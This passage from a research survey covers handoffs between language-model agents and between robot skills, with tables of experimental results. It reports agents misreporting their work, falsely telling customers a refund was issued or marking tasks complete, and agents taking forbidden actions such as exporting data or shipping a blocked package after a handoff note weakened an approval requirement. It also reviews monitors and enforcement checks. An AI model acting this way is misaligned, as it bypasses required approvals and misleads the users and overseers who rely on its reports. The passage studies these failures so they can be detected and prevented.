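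The tasks are set in invented companies and involve matters such as restricted documents, customer-data exports and changes to audit logs. In all 1,296 runs of the main experiment, the reviewer correctly identified the blocker before another model call wrote the note. The executor then chose from a fixed list of actions.

The researchers gave each run two scores. The first records whether the note preserved or weakened the blocker. A note preserves the blocker if it still makes the action depend on resolving it, and weakens the blocker by presenting it as a caveat, postponing it or leaving out essential parts. The second score records whether the executor chose a forbidden action.

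In the control runs, the note passed on the blocker directly. In the other runs, the researchers had the model rewrite it in a particular way. The table shows a selection.

| How the note treated the blocker | Notes that weakened it | Runs with a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Passed it on directly (controls) | 0% | 0% |
| Summarized it in a format that keeps its parts | 27.8% | 0% |
| Cited a similar past case | 38.3% | 24.2% |
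| Worked it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Passed responsibility to the next agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summarized it several times in succession | 97.2% | 31.9% |

Passing responsibility downstream turns an explicit requirement to get approval into an optional check for the next agent. This led to forbidden actions most often, although repeated summarizing damaged more notes. Nearly half of the repeated summaries kept the fallback, which may have given the executor an alternative to the forbidden action.

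Models differed widely in how often they weakened blockers and took forbidden actions. Across all conditions, including the controls, GPT-5.4-mini weakened 22.7% of blockers and never took a forbidden action, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro with extended reasoning weakened 64.8% and took a forbidden action in 58.3% of runs. Reasoning did not reliably prevent these failures. In a smaller set of 68 runs per model, GPT-5.4 took forbidden actions in 17.6% of runs with reasoning and in none without it.

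The note scores rely partly on labels that the models attached to their own notes. As a check, five other models judged 240 notes without knowing how each was produced. By majority vote, they found the blocker weakened in 1.6% of the notes from conditions meant to preserve it and in 90.4% of the rest. They often disagreed with the original scoring about whether a note still identified the responsible authority, so the results on that question are less certain.

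### Repairing the note or only the next action

Sun and colleagues then took 64 notes, nearly all of them damaged, and gave each to two executor setups, for 128 runs per condition. In some conditions they added parts of the original blocker to the note, and in others they changed only the executor's instructions.

| Change | Executor recognized the blocker | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
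| All four parts restored | 99.2% | 0% |
| All but the stop status restored | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| All but the prerequisite restored | 90.6% | 0% |
| Instruction to check for visible authorization | 77.3% | 1.6% |
| Strict authorization instruction | 85.9% | 0% |

The stop status mattered most. In a related test with newly written notes, adding only the stop status cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the prerequisite cut them to 73.4%. In the vendor example, the executor already had the information that approval was missing, so repeating this would change little. It needed to be told that it could not send the summary without approval.

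The experiment's rules partly explain this result. The instructions required the executor to choose a safe alternative if the note contained an explicit blocker and to proceed despite mere caveats, so an executor that follows them will respond strongly to a stop label. Other agents may also need to know the reason for stopping, particularly if a user is pressing them to finish.

The authorization instructions worked almost as well as a full repair, but 95.3% of the notes still had a weakened blocker. These runs also showed the executor the proposed action and possible fallbacks, so the instructions may not account for all of the improvement. If the team saves the note and a third agent reads it next week without the same instructions, that agent may send the summary. An evaluation that checks only the final action would count the first handoff as a success and miss the weakened blocker.

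### How often this happens in ordinary use

The 76.7% and 60.8% figures do not measure how often deployed agents lose requirements. Every task contained an unresolved blocker and a tempting forbidden action, whereas many real handoffs contain neither. The researchers also chose rewrites for their potential to weaken a blocker, and agents may rarely write that way on their own. The executor could not look up the policy and had instructions to ignore caveats.

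The overall rate of forbidden actions depends on all of these conditions. Suppose 2% of handoffs involve an unresolved blocker, 10% of the notes weaken it, and half of the weakened notes lead to a forbidden action. Then one handoff in a thousand ends in a forbidden action. These numbers are invented, and the experiment doesn't establish the real rates. Even its plainer summaries gave very different results. A single light summary weakened the blocker in 25% of 48 runs and led to no forbidden actions. A two-step summary, which the researchers call a normal handoff, weakened it in all 48 runs and led to forbidden actions in 54.2%.

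Requirements also get lost when agents write their own messages. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organizations. The agents used recent models such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. One of the 20 kinds of failure it describes is scope distortion, in which an agent delegates a task but drops, narrows or broadens a condition such as a price ceiling or an approval step.

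In one customer-service run reported by Shekkizhar and colleagues, a legal specialist approved an offer with conditions, including a 7% renewal cap. The coordinator received these conditions but never passed them to the agent in charge of the customer record, and the final record failed the check for them. In a software-release task, a security agent marked a malicious package as blocked, but the release agent shipped it anyway. The release agent had received the full warning, so a better note would not have helped, though software that refused the release might have. The study does not report how often such failures occur.

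### The first counts of failures between agents

The best-known count is an older one from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which introduced MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Six experts read 150 transcripts from five multi-agent systems and noted what went wrong. The researchers used these notes to define 14 kinds of failure in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the result. A language model then labeled 1,642 transcripts from seven systems.

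Misalignment between agents accounted for about 32% of the failures found, but not all of these were handoff problems. The largest kind, at 13.2%, was a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its own action. Withholding information made up 0.85%. In one example, an agent in charge of a phone app didn't tell its supervisor what format the username needed, and the supervisor kept failing to log in. Ignoring another agent's input made up 1.9%, and loss of earlier context, which MAST counts under system design, made up 2.8%.

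MAST has no separate category for a requirement that an agent still mentions but no longer treats as binding. The vendor example would probably count as a failure to follow the task's requirements, which made up 11.8% of failures. That label would attribute the failure to the executor, although the note had already weakened the requirement.

The models are also old. Cemri and colleagues used GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and the newest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a guide for organizations that deploy agents, still cites a figure of roughly one in three, which matches MAST's.

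Later work has not supplied a clear replacement. *MASIF* (2026) labels 1,828 transcripts with a newer model, but more than half come from MAST, and the agents in them still run on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In December 2025, Cemri, Pan and colleagues and researchers at IBM applied MAST to newer models on IT-operations tasks. They found an average of 2.6 kinds of failure per transcript for Gemini 3 Flash and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B, but these averages do not show how many came from handoffs.

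### Following the sender's wrong goal

A receiver can have the correct goal in its instructions and still pursue the wrong one because the sender did. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a stock-trading simulation. The agent's goal, set in its system message, was to maximize profit and ignore carbon emissions, but stakeholders sent messages urging it to invest in cleaner companies. Drift is the share of the budget in stocks that don't serve the stated goal, with uninvested money counted at half weight.

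GPT-4o-mini gave in to the pressure over 30 rounds. Newer models barely drifted when they ran the simulation from the start. Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini for ten more rounds, with the history of GPT-4o-mini's earlier rounds in their context and the profit goal still in the system message.

Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally made it worse. With extended reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal, and GPT-5-mini did so reliably only when the system message included an explicit requirement that the whole budget, including existing investments, go toward that goal.

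In a harder version, the agent first had to reduce emissions and then switch to maximizing profit. GPT-4o-mini handled the first 32 rounds and another ten after the switch was due. Of the models that took over, only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated the drift within ten rounds. Most of the others put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the stocks they already held. They had inherited a portfolio as well as a transcript, so this may be more like the coding agents' working around a bad fix instead of discarding it than like confusion about the goal.

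A history can have this effect even when it is entirely the model's own. In another test, a model pursued profit for 15 rounds, and the researchers then changed the goal in its system message to reducing emissions. Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit.

The results depend on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, the system message told the agent to put insured patients first, while other messages urged it to treat the sickest first. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. Drift here means departing from the system message's instruction, which isn't necessarily worse for the patients. The main trading handoff used one GPT-4o-mini history, with ten runs per receiver, so other histories might rank the models differently.

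Newer models also vary in how much an inherited history affects them. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured whether long coding sessions shift a model away from its usual persona. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted most, GPT-6 hardly at all, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell in between. These tests measured changes in persona, not goals, but the results make it unlikely that all recent models resist inherited histories equally well.

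A weakened requirement and inherited goal drift need different fixes. The executor in the vendor example had only a misleading note, and correcting the note solved the problem. The trading agents already had the right goal in the system message, so repeating it might do little, although more explicit wording helped GPT-5-mini.

Another possible repair is to replace the drifting history with a summary. Choi and colleagues found that summaries reduce the transfer of a sender's habits, and Ganz and colleagues found that they can help coding agents. Menon and colleagues did not test whether summaries prevent goal drift. A summary that removes a sender's drift could also remove a valid requirement, so it is probably safer to summarize the history but copy every open blocker into fixed fields. In the main experiment by Sun and colleagues, summaries that kept such a format weakened fewer blockers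 than any other rewrite.

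## Checking and repairing a handoff while the system runs

Copying open blockers into fixed fields helps only if the next agent, or the software around it, acts on them. A system can therefore check each handoff as it happens. It confirms that the sender has finished and tests whether the current state suits this receiver. It then starts the receiver, repairs the state or stops the handoff. Roboticists have tested most of this process, and developers of language-model agents have tested parts of it.

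### A joint test of done and ready

Rui and colleagues, who made arm's reach part of their moving skill's goal, propose separating the two questions. Let φ_A be the postcondition of skill A, which is true when A has reached its goal. Let ρ_B be a readiness predicate, which is true when skill B can start. The robot moves on from A to B only if

φ_A ∧ ρ_B

holds, meaning that both are true. Software would fill in ρ_B from a template for the type of skill that comes next:

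| Next skill | Ready when |
|---|---|
| Pick up an object | The object is visible and the gripper can reach it |
| Close a door | The door is open, and its handle or edge is visible and within reach |
| Put an object in a container | The robot holds the object, and the container's opening is within reach and looks usable |
| Move to an object | No extra condition |

Nine such templates cover the whole skill library, so nobody has to write a rule for each of the 81 ordered pairs. A vision-language model would check both conditions from the camera images.

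Rui and colleagues tested only the arm's-reach rule, not the joint check. They report an error rate for the judge's verdicts of failure but none for its verdicts of success, so it is unclear how often an unready robot would pass. None of the templates mentions obstacles. When the drawer is open, the arm will hit it on the way to the plate, even if the plate is visible and within reach.

### Measuring the space a skill needs

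Zhang and colleagues traced most of the failures after re-homing to such collisions and built a check for them. The collisions happen because the VLA repeats its usual sweep whatever is in the way. The check relies on that repetition, which makes the VLA's movement predictable.

They ran each skill alone until they had between 37 and 89 successful runs. For each run, software divided the workspace into 1-centimeter cubes and recorded every cube that the arm, the gripper or a carried object passed through. The Skill Envelope of skill k gives, for each cube x, the share of successful runs that passed through it:

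E_k(x) = (number of successful runs that swept x) / N

where N is the number of successful runs. Before the skill starts, the software finds the cubes that each displaced object now occupies and computes two numbers. The peak overlap, m, is the highest value of E_k among those cubes. The total overlap, o, is the sum of E_k over them, in cubic centimeters. A tool called CHECK reports the object as blocking if m is at least 0.05.

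Suppose a skill has 50 recorded runs, and an open drawer occupies five cubes that the arm swept in 40, 30, 10, 1 and 0 of them. The values of E_k are 0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0.02 and 0, so m is 0.8, o is 1.62, and the drawer blocks the skill. A cup whose cubes the arm swept in at most two runs has a peak overlap of 0.04 and doesn't block it. (These numbers are invented.)

Each receiving skill has one envelope, which applies no matter which skill left the object there. Ten skills therefore need ten envelopes, and no one has to record any failures.

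To rank handoffs by risk, Zhang and colleagues also fitted a formula that estimates the probability of success from the overlaps and the arm's remaining pose error. They measured the ranking by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful handoff scores better than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On 429 handoffs not used in the fitting, the envelope score reached 0.902, while the best of three vision-language models, Qwen4-Max, reached 0.793.

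The gap was wider among handoffs from the same sender, at 0.834 against 0.666. When the picture shows an open drawer, the vision-language model flags nearly every skill that follows, because the picture doesn't show which path the policy will take. The fitted formula also worked on new kinds of obstacle. After fitting on data without drawers, it scored 0.912 on a test across object categories, compared with 0.681 for a lookup table of past results.

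### Clearing the obstruction

When CHECK finds a blocking object, ordinary code moves it out of the way. A routine of about 30 lines closes a drawer by pushing it, which worked in 98.6% of attempts, while asking π0.5 to close the drawer worked in 1 of 280. For loose objects, a second tool called FREE finds the nearest spot on the table outside the envelopes of all remaining skills. The arm then returns to its starting pose and the software checks again.

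Across all 640 two-skill handoffs, this raised success from 82.8% with re-homing alone to 92.3%, nearly matching the 92.8% reached when the simulator itself put everything back. It worked less well for objects that were hard to reach, such as bottles on top of a cabinet, where the software found a feasible plan in only 43.5% of cases.

When the task requires the drawer to be open at the end, the planner runs the drawer-opening skill last if it can. Otherwise, it closes the drawer and reopens it after everything else is done.

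On 128 chains of three or four skills, planning and repair together completed 93.8%, compared with 29.7% for skills run in random order with re-homing. Much of that gain may come from the better order. In a more even comparison, two language models were given the same goals, and each ran the skills with or without the envelope tools. Without the tools, the agent relied on a vision-language model's judgment of the scene. The tools raised completion from 84.0% to 91.4%. On 35 BOSS chains with a small imitation policy, they raised it from 25.7% to 60.0%.

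The check is also fast. One depth image takes about a third of a second to process, and 87.8% of the handoffs were clear, so the system could start the next skill without consulting the language model. Successful chains finished 5.6 times faster than they did with the agent that had no tools.

Zhang and colleagues ran all of these tests in simulation. They have not yet tested the method on a physical robot, where shiny surfaces can leave holes in the depth image and cameras can drift out of calibration. The envelope also covers only collisions with displaced objects. It leaves out the objects the next skill is meant to handle, so it can't detect a block held by the wrong side or a target that has moved out of view. It would also raise false alarms for a policy that can steer around obstacles.

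### Transition rules in words

A rule written in words can cover some of these cases. Xu, Shang and Ferrara (2026), in *Don't Drop the BATON*, describe a language-model agent that controls a frozen VLA and learns three kinds of rule by trial and error:

- A readiness condition says when to start the VLA within a subtask. To place something in a basket, for example, the gripper must be inside the basket's rim.
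- An entry condition says what the scene must look like when one subtask follows another. If opening a door has left the wrist rotated, the agent turns it back with a scripted movement.
- An execution constraint says how an earlier subtask must end. If the object has to go into a tight space, the agent picks a grasp that leaves enough clearance.

A verifier agent checks the first two against camera images while the robot works. The third resembles transition feasibility because it makes the sender's behavior depend on later skills, but the agent chooses among stored strategies instead of retraining a policy.

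BATON learns each subtask separately and then joins neighbors into longer and longer pieces. If one subtask takes T attempts to first succeed, a chain of K subtasks takes about KT attempts this way, compared with about T^K if every attempt has to get through the whole task. For T = 3 and K = 5, that is about 15 attempts instead of 243. When two pieces work separately but fail once joined, the agent can also attribute the failure to the boundary between them.

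On 26 simulated household tasks, BATON completed 63.5%, while a comparison agent with the same VLA, language model and starting memory completed 23.1%. The transition rules don't account for all of this difference, because the comparison agent also practiced differently, on whole tasks. But with BATON's practice unchanged, removing any one of the three kinds of rule cut its success rate to roughly 38% on average, a relative drop of 39%. The two kinds that concern the boundary between subtasks mattered most. On a real robot arm, BATON completed 19 of 40 trials and the comparison agent completed 11.

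No experiment compares BATON with Skill Envelopes on the same tasks. BATON's rules can describe a grip or a viewing angle, which a swept volume can't. But the rules depend on a model interpreting an image, which was the weaker method for predicting collisions. Each entry condition is also specific to a pair of subtasks, so a new pair may need new practice.

### Acting after a stall

Instead of checking first, a system can start the skill and watch for trouble. Wagh and colleagues trained a small network to estimate from each camera image how far the current skill has progressed. If the estimate stops rising for long enough, the monitor reports a stall. They had also tried an alarm that goes off when the next image differs from the predicted one. It did worse than chance, because a stuck robot's images are very easy to predict.

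In simulation, the progress monitor had an AUROC of 0.903, and at the chosen setting it caught 95% of stalls with a false-alarm rate of 7%. After an alarm, a learned policy moves the drawer back to its usual position, the arm returns to its home pose, and the skill resumes. The researchers also fine-tuned the skills on the imperfect states this repair leaves.

| Condition | Three-skill chains completed |
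|---|---|
| No recovery | 7.6% |
| Re-home and retry, same number of extra steps | 12.9% |
| Monitor and repair | 17.5% |
| Monitor, repair and fine-tuned skills | 26.5% |
| Simulator restores the scene exactly | 51.8% |

Only the full system and the exact reset were significantly better than no recovery. Even with perfect knowledge of when to step in, the system completed only 22.6% of chains, so better detection wouldn't have closed the gap. The weak part is the repair, which moves only drawers, so the completion rate for chains blocked by a loose object stayed at zero.

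Repair can also do harm. When the next skill was meant to operate the drawer, restoring the drawer undid useful work. Success rates on two such chains were 21% and 10%, compared with 30% and 20% with a plain retry. A readiness test would avoid this if it took the next skill into account, as the envelope check does by ignoring that skill's own targets.

The monitor did much worse on a real arm. Its AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.67, which is indistinguishable from chance with only 45 trials, and it caught half of the failures with a 26% false-alarm rate. An external camera often can't show that a grasp has failed. The repair rescued 3 of 21 flagged attempts, compared with none of 19 without it.

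Zhang and colleagues compare the two approaches most directly. When they repaired drawers only after the skill had run into trouble, the success rate was 84.4% for the middle drawer and 80.0% for the top one. When they checked first, the rates were 95.6% and 94.0%. A late repair starts after a collision, which may have moved something else. But an advance check finds only the problems its designers anticipated, while a stall monitor can detect a problem without identifying its cause, so there is good reason to use both.

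A third kind of recovery gives the policy a familiar goal without changing the scene. *Back to the Familiar Future* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a VLA that predicts an image of the near future and then chooses actions to reach it. If the robot has already gone off course, the predicted image may be wrong too, so the system generates 12 milestones before the robot moves. After a disturbance, a learned selector picks the milestone most likely to lead to success and holds it fixed as the goal.

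The experimenters shifted the gripper, shifted an object or knocked one over mid-task. The success rate rose from 56.3% to 74.0% when the system was given the moment of the disturbance, and to 64.4% when it had to detect the disturbance on its own. These disturbances occurred within one skill. At a handoff, however, the receiver's first image may already be unfamiliar, so the milestones would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps the skill's isolated runs.

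### Whether a language-model agent is done

Software agents often report that they have finished a task, and the simplest check is whether the report has the right format. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) shows that passing this check is little evidence that the task is done. The agents in the study handled simulated customer-service cases and had to end each message with a tag for the current stage: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. The researchers compared each tag with the actual state of the customer's account or device.

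Nine of the eleven models in the main test never produced a malformed tag, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 named the right stage in only 6% to 12% of their reports during the work. They mostly named a stage they had already passed. A strict format check can also reject correct reports. It rejected every tag from GPT-6 Astra, which had wrapped its replies in a data format. Without the wrapper, all of the model's reports during the work were correct. After the work was complete, only 48.1% were correct, and the rest described finished tasks as unfinished.

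If an agent reports completion too late, the next agent may repeat work, while an early report may cause it to start from an unfinished state. Handing over a task may encourage early reports. In scripted tasks, Wang, Wang and Wu removed the tool needed for the remaining step and told the model that another system would handle it. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although just as much work remained. These reports may have referred only to the model's own part, but a system that treats them as completion of the whole task would stop too soon.

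*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed customer-service runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In 36% of them, the agent falsely told the customer that it had done something, such as issuing a refund.

A second language model that read the run was little help. None of five judges exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 at separating false claims from real successes, even with the full task specification, because confident wording misled them. The judges were models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer ones may do better. A simple classifier based on word patterns reached about 0.83 on new tasks. It needs labeled examples from each domain, however, and its usefulness depends on how many runs people are willing to review:

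| Runs flagged for review | False claims caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% |

Among runs that ended in either success or a false claim, about 7% ended in a false claim. In 1,000 such runs, flagging 20% instead of 10% adds 100 reviews and catches about 12 more false claims. The extra reviews are worthwhile if catching one false claim is worth the effort of more than about eight reviews, which is probably true for an irreversible payment but not for a misfiled note.

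A more direct check inspects the work product. In *Bounded Loops* (2026), code that the agent cannot reach examines the result and decides whether the task is complete. The logged test result in KC and Budathoki's structured note is a similar check. Such a check is only as reliable as its tests, and the failed work in SWE-Residual typically passed nearly all of its tests. *Bounded Loops* therefore treats the checking code as needing measurement too. Like φ_A, a check of the work product shows at best that the sender is done.

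### Enforcing the state of the task

Li and colleagues, who compared summaries with recent transcript sections, point out that the receiving agent can repeat an operation even when the handoff message correctly records it as complete.

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, measured how much it helps to do more than show the agent the record. Their agent managed a ten-step purchasing project. The simulated user asked for steps out of order, canceled one, and sometimes mentioned finished steps again. A run succeeded only if the agent carried out each required step the correct number of times and did nothing else.

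The agent received the project's state in one of four ways: only through the conversation, as an accurate checklist, as an instruction each turn (for example, that a step was already done), or through that instruction plus software that blocked any action not allowed in that state. The software counted a step as done only if it had a receipt for that step, whatever the agent claimed.

| How the state reached the agent | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
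|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Accurate checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Instruction each turn | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| Instruction and enforcement | 98% | 95% | 98% |

In one run, the checklist marked a step as done, and the agent acknowledged this but repeated the step. Enforcement helped most with models that tend to ignore what they read. For the larger model with reasoning, enforcement did only slightly better than instructions alone. Without reasoning, its advantage depended partly on how the researchers scored replies that cite a step while declining to do it.

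Enforcement has weaknesses of its own:

- It can refuse an action but can't make the agent perform one, so a forgotten step stays forgotten.
- It enforces errors in the record. When the researchers corrupted an average of 0.8 entries per run, success fell from 98% to 72%.
- It can misread a request. After another model had reworded the user's messages, success fell from 100% to 78%.
- A refusal can go unnoticed. With the smaller model, 70 of 86 replies whose action the software had refused still read as if the work were done. Notifying the agent in the same turn eliminated such replies.

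The last problem matters particularly at a handoff, because the next agent may receive the sender's message without the software's log.

Results on other tasks suggest that enforcement suits questions a record can settle, such as whether an approval exists. On airline customer service, enforcement raised the larger model's success rate from 39% to 54% but made no difference for the smaller model, which rarely broke the rules. On a test where the agent had to recognize from ordinary text that something was due, enforcing the software's judgment lowered the smaller model's score from 63% to 55%.

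*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes rule-enforcing software that can block a forbidden call, redirect it to a safe alternative, or pass it to a person. The software also filters incoming results that violate a rule and, at the end of a session, reminds the agent of duties it has not met. But rules that govern only actions may leave a damaged handoff note unrepaired, as Sun and colleagues' authorization check did.

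### Checking the receiver's plan before it acts

Deng and colleagues, whose example was an agent that has paid an invoice but not sent the receipt, built the closest counterpart to the robot loop. Their system works in three stages:

1. Before the new agent proposes anything, the system writes a contract that lists what is already fixed and what remains to be done. For the invoice, the payment is fixed and the receipt is still owed. Nobody can change the contract after this point.
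2. The new agent plans all the remaining work. Where possible, it rehearses on a copy of the environment, so it can see the results of its actions without sending any real email.
3. The system compares the whole plan with the contract. It refuses a plan that pays again or never sends the receipt. If the plan passes, the system carries it out and accepts the task as complete only when real receipts confirm every item.

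Checking actions one at a time would catch the second payment but not the missing receipt, because an omitted step leaves no action to refuse. Checking the full plan also prevents the agent from getting stuck halfway through an irreversible change.

Across five test environments, GPT-5.4-mini handing over to GPT-5.5 in this way averaged 70.8%, at about a third of the cost of using GPT-5.5 alone, which averaged 69.6%. These figures are for the whole system, including the savings from the cheaper model, so they don't isolate the effect of the check. In a separate audit, the system recovered 62 of 68 obligations to make a lasting change. The other six were missing from the contract, and no later check will catch such an omission, which is the system's main weakness.

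The system doesn't repair a bad plan. If it can't validate a plan within its budget, it refuses, even if a valid one exists. If restarting would be unsafe, someone then has to take over from where the work left off.

### Robot checks without a tested counterpart

A rehearsed plan shows that the receiver can propose a complete continuation, but not how likely it is to succeed from the files and transcript it inherited. A Skill Envelope or an initiation set gives that kind of estimate for a robot skill. No published experiment appears to have tested such an estimate for language-model agents before the receiver starts. Replay tests before a model change give an average for a pair of models, so they don't assess the particular state a receiver inherits.

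Stall monitors have a counterpart in the small models that predict whether a coding agent's run will fail, but most of the robot's repairs have none. The envelope method finds the one object in the way, moves it and checks again. For a transcript, that would mean finding the passage that misleads this receiver, correcting it and testing readiness again. The summaries in the coding experiments instead rewrote the whole transcript at once, and nobody checked whether the result suited the receiver before it began. There also seems to be no test of BATON's lookahead, in which the sender would choose how to do its part according to which agent comes next, or of steering a language model back toward the kind of state it usually works from.

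A readiness estimate would be the easiest of these to try. Researchers could save a few hundred interrupted tasks, run each receiver several times from each saved task, and train a classifier on the outcomes. They would have to test the classifier on senders that were not in its training data, because it could otherwise score well by identifying which model wrote the transcript.
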